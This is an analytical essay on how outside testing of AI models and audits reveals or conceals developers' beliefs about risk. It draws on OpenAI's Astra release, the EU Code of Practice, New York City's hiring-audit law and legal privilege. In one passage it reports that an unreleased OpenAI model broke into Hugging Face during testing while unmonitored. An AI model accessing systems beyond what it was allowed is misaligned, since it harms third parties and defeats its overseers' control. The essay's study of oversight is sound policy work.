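Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra's release. At the time, officials were still working out how the government would review models before release, including how long a review would take and who would have access. So a developer deciding whether to request a test could not yet know what a worrying result would lead to.

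Most of the burden on OpenAI came from the risk itself rather than from disclosing it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and its framework would have required this even if it had told nobody. By publishing, OpenAI gave up the chance to keep customers, rivals and officials from learning the reason for the delay.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It based the rating on automated tests and expert-led assessments, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. The announcement mentions outside attempts to break the safeguards but names no outside organisation behind the rating, so readers could not tell from it how much outsiders had contributed to OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI left further details to the system card, the technical report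 that accompanies a release. It released Astra two days after the announcement.

### How confidentiality contains the leak

Outside testers sign confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. The company has published illustrative contract excerpts, which make the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester under such a contract would need OpenAI's consent to announce that the company had ordered an extra round of hacking tests. The excerpts also restrict the release of results from models that are not yet public, which limits leakage when an inference would be most valuable.

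The same terms reduce the tester's independence. OpenAI reviews and approves publications from these assessments, and says it does so to protect confidential information and check facts. METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, have both published reports after this review. Their reports show that OpenAI gives permission, but not how often it has asked for changes or refused. A developer could use this power of approval to keep a competitor from learning about a model's strengths or to delay an embarrassing finding.

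OpenAI also gives testers some of its own results to show where a model has improved. Testers learn far more about the company's beliefs from these results than from the request itself. Seeing the results can save time, especially if the test lasts only a few days, but it may also draw testers towards problems that OpenAI has already found. Testers who ran their own checks before seeing the results would be less exposed to that influence. OpenAI does describe these evaluations as open-ended and lets outside teams use their own methods.

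OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline the payment. It says payment never depends on the result, but it still decides whom to ask next time and, under the framework, whether to ask anyone.

### When the company misjudges its model

Letting the developer decide when outside testing is needed works only if the developer recognises that something may be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the developer's own tests lead it to suspect 6 of those 10. Even if it asks outsiders to examine every model it suspects, the other 4 dangerous models will not get the deeper check.

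OpenAI made this kind of misjudgement about monitoring in 2026. One of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that underestimates a model in the same way would see no reason to call in outside testers.

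OpenAI responded to the incident by relying less on case-by-case judgement. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the model. On outside testing, the announcement states only that OpenAI intends to involve external organisations as the framework develops.

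Developers can also withdraw their own rules. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anyone who draws conclusions from a missing audit needs to know which rules applied at the time.

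A company's request for testing reveals less about its concerns if it has already promised an outside party that it will have its systems tested. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked these agreements to a White House accord in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Hiring the evaluators was therefore weak evidence of new concern about any particular model, though what OpenAI asked each of them to examine could still reveal something.

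## The EU Code of Practice: outside evaluation unless a model is exempt

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when a model needs outside testing. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes outside evaluation the default, and a developer must justify an exemption to release a model without it. An evaluator's presence therefore reveals much less about what the developer believes, though outsiders can still infer something from whether the developer claims an exemption.

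### A voluntary way to comply with a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice details how developers can meet this requirement. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

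Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while others must show compliance some other way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A signatory that skipped an outside evaluation without an exemption could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance, but would not automatically have broken the Act.

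### The rule and its exemptions

The Code's safety chapter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to running their own tests (Appendix 3.5). This evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that precedes the model's release on the EU market. A signatory must repeat that assessment if something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability.

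The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so a model may be exempt for one but not another. Every signatory has to consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it searched early, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint a qualified one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search, so other kinds may also count. After a failed search, the signatory must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

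Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They should get adequate access, including to a version of the model with few or no safeguards where appropriate. They should also get enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though some commissioned audits allow only a few days.

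### When a model counts as similar

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full assessment under the Code. In the second case, the developer must have found the model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have received the model's report. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer that built the reference model is presumed to know it well.

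The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. On lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must have no reasonable grounds, including any known difference between the models, to believe that the risk has materially increased.

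A smaller, cheaper version of last year's model would probably be exempt. A model with the same general ability but a clearly higher hacking score would need an outside evaluation of its cyberattack risk, though perhaps not of its manipulation risk.

Lightweight benchmarks can miss a danger that appears only when skilled testers work with a model for weeks. The Code includes a safety margin to account for measurement error and missing information, but the developer still applies the tests. A developer that underestimates its model could claim the exemption in good faith, just as OpenAI could fail to request outside testing under its own framework.

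Small increases could also add up over several releases. A model that used the exemption has skipped part of the full assessment, so it arguably cannot serve as a reference for the next model. On that reading, a developer could not rely on a single old evaluation for a long series of upgrades by comparing each model only with the one before it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work.

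### The dispute over making evaluation the default

The drafters argued with industry for months over whether to require outside assessment. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called the requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the Code. Writing for interface, a think tank, during the last round of drafting, they proposed assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

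They argued that a developer relying on internal tests both chooses the tests and judges the results. Because testers of AI models have so much freedom over method, a company under commercial pressure has many ways to skew the result. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of medical devices, machinery and the largest online platforms, and that small businesses building on a model have little power to demand evidence of its safety.

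The main practical objection was the shortage of evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments and that the lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent. Soder and Oueslati accepted that the field was young but argued that this was a reason to require outside evaluation, since new evaluators would have little reason to enter the market without certain demand. Exempting developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one lets the requirement begin before there are enough evaluators, and the exemption should matter less as their number grows.

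The final Code includes a search of 20 business days, the same length as the four weeks in interface's proposal. But it also exempts similar models, which the proposal did not. The Code is also narrower because Appendix 3.5 requires only model evaluations, whereas Soder and Oueslati wanted outsiders to review how the company manages risk as well. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed parts of the final text but asked for more detail about external evaluations.

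The case for exempting similar models is that evaluating every minor variant would take up scarce evaluators' time and teach them little. But the exemption again relies on the developer's own judgement, which the rule was designed to limit.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays?

The Code defines "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

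This was probably not intended to exclude everyone who accepts the developer's money, though a strict reader could take it that way. The Code has signatories appoint the evaluators themselves, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office asked experts what standards evaluators should meet "when engaged by GPAI [general-purpose AI] model providers". An evaluator can accept a fee without depending on it, for example if it has enough other work to afford losing a client.

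Few evaluators have that much other work. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the drafting chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal fees from these companies would need at least 10 of them as clients to keep each to 10% of its income, the stricter of the limits used in other fields. With 5 clients, each would supply 20%.

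The AI Office is still developing a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It presented a proposal in July 2026 to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office published its response in October but described its views as subject to change. A paid evaluator can therefore probably meet the definition, but the office has not settled how large a client can become before the evaluator no longer does.

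One way the default helps independence is that a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can look for another firm but cannot simply stop having its new models evaluated. British companies were in the same position before they could drop their audits. A developer that needs an evaluation before launch also has a reason to accept reasonable terms, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce. Even so, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as weaker than the companies they deal with, facing possible conflicts of interest, and working without uniform rules.

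The developer still chooses the evaluator. It must explain the choice to the AI Office, but only in terms of the evaluator's qualifications, so it could easily defend choosing a well-qualified firm with a reputation for leniency. The Code does forbid developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass those tests.

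The Code protects publication more strongly after a model's release than before it. It separately requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access to released models, again with an exception for similar models. Developers normally cannot delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for evaluations before release, so a contract requiring the developer's approval could still delay publication.

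### What an evaluation reveals

When outside evaluation is the default, an outsider who learns that a model was evaluated can infer that its developer did not use an exemption. That can still change the outsider's estimate of the model's risk, because exempt models are, as a group, safer than the rest.

Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 60 are minor updates and 40 are more capable than any earlier model. Developers privately rate 2 of the updates and 18 of the more capable models as high-risk. Outsiders evaluate all 40 of the more capable models and none of the updates. Someone who knows only that a model was evaluated would estimate a 45% chance (18 of 40) that its developer rates it high-risk. For a model that wasn't evaluated, the estimate would be about 3% (2 of 60).

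These figures are close to those for worried developers who commission audits by choice, but here an observer learns about the developer's private risk belief only by learning which group the model belongs to. An observer who already knew that the model was unusually capable, perhaps from its benchmark scores, would start at 45% and stay there after hearing about the evaluation.

The similarity tests still leave a smaller leak. A developer that knows of a material increase in risk cannot honestly claim the exemption, even if the benchmark scores have not moved. Suppose developers therefore send the 2 high-risk updates to outside evaluators, along with a routine selection of 6 of the other 58. Someone who learns that evaluators are examining a minor update would now raise their estimate of the chance that it is high-risk from 3% to 25%, because 2 of the 8 evaluated updates are. The leak arises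 because outsiders cannot attribute the evaluation to the published scores, and developers could shrink it by having more harmless updates evaluated.

The exemption applies to each risk separately, so an evaluation's scope can also reveal information. If a developer hires outsiders to test only hacking, it may have claimed the similarity exemption for the other risks.

The Code entitles evaluators to relevant information, which can include the developer's past test results, so they have less need to guess once the work begins.

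### What a missing evaluation reveals

If a signatory follows the Code but a model has had no outside evaluation, the signatory has claimed either that the model is similar to another one or that it could not find a suitable evaluator. A claim of similarity is mildly reassuring, because the developer has told the regulator that it sees no material increase in risk. If the search failed, the model may be new and highly capable, and no outsider has checked it.

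The public may not be able to tell which exemption applies. Signatories need not publish a summary of their risk report for a similar model, so if a developer publishes a summary that mentions no outside evaluator, it is more likely that the developer looked for one and failed to find one. But some developers may publish summaries for every model, even when they don't have to.

A failed search for an evaluator mostly reflects who was available, but the developer sets the fee, the deadline and the terms of access, so it could make an offer that no good evaluator would accept. It might do this to avoid outside scrutiny if it is worried about its model, or to save time if it is confident. The AI Office would have to judge from the developer's justification whether the search was genuine. It should be harder to claim credibly that no evaluator could be found now than in 2025, since the office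 found 20 organisations with relevant expertise to invite to its 2026 workshop, although some may have qualified through work on AI policy instead of testing.

A public call for evaluators also leaks information. It suggests that the developer is preparing a model it does not expect to be exempt, and the expertise requested may show which risk is involved. If the call stays open for 20 business days and the evaluation takes another 20, rivals could learn of the model at least eight weeks before its release. They could not tell from the call whether the developer was worried about the risk, because a confident developer would also have to search.

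A developer can avoid most of this by approaching evaluators privately, if the AI Office accepts that as an adequate search. It could also keep a general call open all year for all four risks, so that the call wouldn't be tied to a particular release.

### Why the AI Office has little need to infer

Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, with nothing redacted unless national security law requires it. In the report, the developer must estimate each systemic risk, justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also provide all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

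In the report, the developer also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why the model was exempt from outside evaluation. An official who can read the developer's own estimate of cyberattack risk doesn't need to infer it from the fact that the company hired a hacking specialist.

Inference could still help the AI Office before it receives the report. The Office may let a company acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Developers must also notify the Commission earlier, when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so a public call for evaluators would seldom be the first sign of a new one. However, a model that a company uses only internally may have no report.

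Direct reporting also depends on the developer being candid. Officials can check its report by inferring its concerns from the tests it ordered. If the developer reported little concern about hacking but had ordered several extra rounds of hacking tests, officials would have good reason to ask why.

A report can be honest and still leave out important judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make consequential choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is less true of signatories, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and provide that information if the AI Office asks, although officials have to know what to ask for.

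The public gets much less information. If publication is necessary, signatories may release only a summary with high-level results and remove sensitive commercial information. Customers, investors and rivals therefore still have reason to draw conclusions from who is testing a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

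Outsiders can't easily tell how often signatories have used the exemptions, because signatories justify them in reports to the AI Office that they need not publish in full. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' use of outside testing with the Code's standards. Such a comparison can show who tested a model, but not whether a developer with a gap in its testing claimed the exemption for similar models, looked for evaluators without success or simply fell short. Some of the eight were also not obliged to follow the Code, which is voluntary.

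The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered independent external evaluations, security and the monitoring of released models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said officials wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they followed up outside safety recommendations. These questions concern whether evaluators could do the job properly, as well as whether an evaluation took place.

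Outsiders could misread these requests, just as they could misread a developer's decision to hire an auditor. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company may therefore have received a request because officials knew less about it, rather than because they considered its models more dangerous. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48 notes that a request does not by itself establish a breach.

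The Commission is also preparing to rely less on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* contains rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give the Commission access and how it selects independent experts. The Commission's choice to test a particular model would reveal more about its own concerns than about the developer's.

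The Commission has limited capacity for such work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, while the Code's drafting chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. With so few staff, the Commission will probably keep relying on developer-chosen evaluators for most outside testing.

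## New York City's hiring audits and audits run through lawyers

A developer that follows the EU's Code has to justify to a regulator any decision to skip an outside evaluation. New York City also made outside audits the default, for software that employers use to choose staff. But an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its software doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone. Most employers have published no audit, and outsiders can't tell which of them had one to publish.

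### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a manager's.

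If an employer gives an automated score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law covers the scoring software because the score counts more than either of the other factors. The same software isn't covered if the employer gives each factor a third. Outsiders can't see these weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken its definition of covered software.

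An employer may use covered software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the software advances, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

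The employer must post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least 10 business days before using it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these rules. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), this law doesn't require an employer to act on a poor result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

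The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and during the audit it cannot work for the employer or the software's vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors, so employers choose their own. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had done early audits in-house because they considered another department of the company independent. Their interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could also sell advice to the same client, and two said that advice paid better than audits. One auditor said that it would be easy to pick data that gave "stellar results", but that their own firm would not do so.

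### What an employer gives away by publishing

An employer that posts an audit effectively concedes that the law covers its software, and therefore that the software heavily influences its hiring. At least one employer tried to avoid this concession by posting its audit under a long disclaimer saying that, in the employer's opinion, the law did not apply.

The employer also publishes figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination claim. Under US law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Federal agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of such a disadvantage, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum ratio, but it requires employers to publish the same statistic.

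Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that no federal body had offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for results they publish to comply with a local law. Even a good result, such as a ratio above 0.8, doesn't guarantee that an employer will win in court.

Failure to publish carries a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 in the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, though other discrimination cases can cost far more. The fines matter only if the city imposes them, and a DCWP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had not received any complaints (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools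 Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*).

### Why silence is not proof of a violation

To find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a determined job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

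Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

An employer with no visible audit might not use this kind of software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its software. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit and withheld it, posted it somewhere the students couldn't find, or told applicants about the software by email or post. Only some of these would break the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can't confirm either compliance or a violation. They can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

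Of the 26 employers that replied to emails about the study, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check those claims.

A hypothetical city with 1,000 employers shows how much this uncertainty hides. Covered software is used by 100 of them, and it has an impact ratio below 0.8 at 40. Audits are published by 2 of those 40 employers and by 30 of the 60 with better ratios.

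If a job seeker finds no audit for an employer, that employer is one of 968 silent ones, 38 of which have covered software with a poor ratio. The chance that the employer has such software is 3.9%, compared with 4% before the search, so the job seeker learns almost nothing from the missing audit. If the city published a list of the 100 employers with covered software, the job seeker would learn much more. Of the 68 silent employers on that list, 38 have poor ratios, so a missing audit would raise the chance from 40% to 56%. Without such a list, unravelling can't begin, because job seekers have no reason to suspect an employer with a good result if it stays silent.

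Wright and colleagues similarly recommend changing the law to cover any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also recommend that employers publish their audits in a common repository.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

In the hypothetical city, 30 of the 32 published audits show good ratios, although only 60 of the 100 covered employers have them. The real audits are similarly favorable, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told the researchers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule.

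Several audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it, which may explain the difference. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have advised these clients that breaking the local law was less risky than giving a plaintiff evidence. The researchers also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the software in New York.

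The good results may have explanations other than withheld audits. An employer can drop a poor tool, or give it less weight, before having anything to publish. One company told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in the city. Auditors may also have left out unfavourable figures within the rules, which let them exclude any group making up less than 2% of the data. About 20% of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

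The law leaves publication to the employer, so clients that withhold audits limit the auditor's independence. An auditor that complains to the city about a client hiding a poor result can expect to lose that client and any advisory work.

More audits appeared later, but they were still rare. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies in the first months after enforcement began. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That software often includes AI, but much of it may fall outside the law.

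Even the published reports don't always show whether a tool is fair to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that many tools might break the four-fifths rule if the audits accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results, so readers could check whether a tool had become fairer only if they had saved a copy.

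### Enforcement began with the employers that had published

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

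The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they examined the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, public posting and the auditors' independence.

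All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had found their published audits. Officials therefore checked the paperwork of employers that had at least tried to comply, while a company that had posted nothing was much less likely to attract attention. An employer deciding whether to publish its first audit could reasonably see this as another reason to wait.

The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources for broader enforcement. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to create a process for finding violations proactively, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Reviewing published audits more strictly without searching for missing ones could give employers even more reason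 not to publish.

The law firm DLA Piper advised employers to have outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits and fix any gaps before the city noticed them. An employer could use the same arrangement to test its software privately, then decide whether to keep using it and how much weight to give its output, and the public would see only the final decision.

### Hiring the auditor through a lawyer

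US law offers companies two main ways to keep such a review out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers, or experts working for them, prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company may be able to withhold an expert's report on its software but not the software's records of rejected applicants.

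If a company hires the auditor itself, the report is usually an ordinary business document that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand. Companies therefore often have their law firm hire the expert and direct the work. A case about a data breach at the US bank Capital One shows that this may not protect the report from disclosure.

In 2015 Capital One hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to help if it suffered a breach. On 19 July 2019 the bank discovered that an intruder had accessed its systems. The breach affected data on about 100 million people in the United States. Five days after the discovery, the bank and its outside law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed a new agreement with Mandiant. Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020) describes the work as incident response, forensic analysis and repair. Mandiant prepared its report at the law firm's direction.

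Customers sued and asked for the report. On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June. The court accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant began its investigation. But as Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains, the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have prepared the report in substantially the same form without the litigation, and it could not do so.

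The older contract was an important part of the problem because the new agreement asked for the same analysis as the 2015 one, as Hutnik (2020) notes in *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*. A bank that has lost its customers' data needs to know how the intruder got in, whether or not anyone sues. The report had also reached many employees outside the legal department, external auditors, and regulators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020). Sharing it so widely made it look more like a business document than preparation for a trial.

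Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) observes that the bank and its lawyers seemed to have followed standard practice. National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* states that the only issue before the district judge was work-product protection, so the ruling doesn't settle when attorney-client privilege would protect a similar report. Other courts also need not follow the ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

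### Which AI audits a company could protect

By the same reasoning, an AI developer would struggle to protect a routine audit before each release. It would need the audit for business reasons, would probably use a standing contract, and would want its engineers to read the findings. A court could easily conclude that the auditor would have written much the same report without the threat of a lawsuit.

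A special review after a serious incident would be easier to protect with legal privilege. If the developer expected a lawsuit, its lawyers could hire a new firm, write questions about legal responsibility and show the answers to only a few people. Commissioning such a review also reveals the most about the developer's private beliefs about risk, because it departs from routine. Privilege is therefore most useful for hiding the audits whose existence would tell outsiders the most.

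When a company hires an auditor through counsel, the auditor still learns something about the company. An expert called by a litigation firm instead of the safety team can guess that the company expects legal trouble. If the company later claims work-product protection, it also has to tell the court that it was preparing for litigation when it ordered the review. Its opponents may then learn when it began to worry, even if they never see the report.

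The precautions that protect a report can make it less useful for safety. Engineers may need the full findings to repair a model, and a regulator may need them to decide whether the repair is good enough. Each extra reader makes it harder to argue that the report was only for the lawyers. A developer can try to avoid this by ordering separate reports for the engineers and the legal defence, but then it pays twice, and its opponents can probably obtain the engineers' version.

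Privilege also restricts the auditor more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement does. OpenAI's outside testers need permission to publish, but the company has sometimes given it. If lawyers have hired the auditor to prepare a defence, publishing even a favourable finding could weaken the client's claim that related material is privileged, so the client has a legal reason to refuse every request to publish. The lawyers also owe loyalty to the client, and they can decide which questions the auditor answers and whether it writes a report. The client may get good private advice from such an audit, but the public can't rely on it as independent assurance.

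### Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

The main argument for letting companies keep results private is that they might otherwise avoid testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will test and disclose unless the law requires disclosure.

The reason is what buyers infer from silence. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth £20, £40, £60, £80 or £100 to a buyer, and the seller can't find out which without a £5 test. If sellers may hide their results, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and found it to be worth £20, so a silent seller gets £20. A seller who tests and discloses the result gets £60 on average, or £55 after paying for the test, so every seller tests.

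Now suppose the law makes sellers disclose any result they have. Buyers can believe a seller who says it has no results, because hiding a result would be illegal. They pay an untested seller the average value, £60. A seller that tested would still get £60 on average but would have to pay £5 for the test, so no seller tests.

This result depends on the law leaving the seller free not to test. Local Law 144 should solve the problem by requiring both a test and publication, but an employer can avoid both duties by deciding that its software isn't covered, and the city has rarely checked. The second half of the example also doesn't fit the clients who paid for audits and hid them, because buyers there could trust that nobody was hiding a result.

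The example also assumes that a test only reveals what a product is worth. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that can raise the product's value. A survey that only confirms that a house is sound lets its owner charge more without improving the house, so sellers may spend too much on such surveys, whereas a survey that finds a leak in time to repair it creates value. Shavell concludes that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose in both cases, and that only buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. On this account, the risk that mandatory disclosure would reduce testing is a weak argument for letting an AI developer hide its results, since the developer is the seller.

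But Shavell's conclusion may not carry over to a seller who already knows a lot. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who know more than buyers even before investigating. In that case, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure can be better under certain conditions. AI developers usually know more than their customers before they hire an auditor. A developer that already suspects a problem has more to fear from a duty to publish the audit's findings than one that doesn't know what to expect.

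Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that courts, as well as regulators, can press companies to disclose risks by holding them liable for keeping quiet, as in cases over medicines, cars and tobacco. In their model, secrecy is better only when the extra testing it encourages is worth more than the information customers lose. This can happen even when companies are liable for harm caused by their carelessness, but not under strict liability. But AI developers might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so even strict liability might not have its full effect on them.

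These arguments are mostly about whether a company must reveal its results. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, asks what happens if outsiders can't see whether a company is testing at all. In this model, a decision-maker such as a regulator decides whether a product stays on the market, and has a higher safety standard than the company. If the regulator is already inclined to keep the product, hidden tests with optional disclosure can leave both sides better off than visible tests, but only when the two safety standards are far enough apart. When the standards are closer, hidden testing benefits the company and leaves the regulator worse off.

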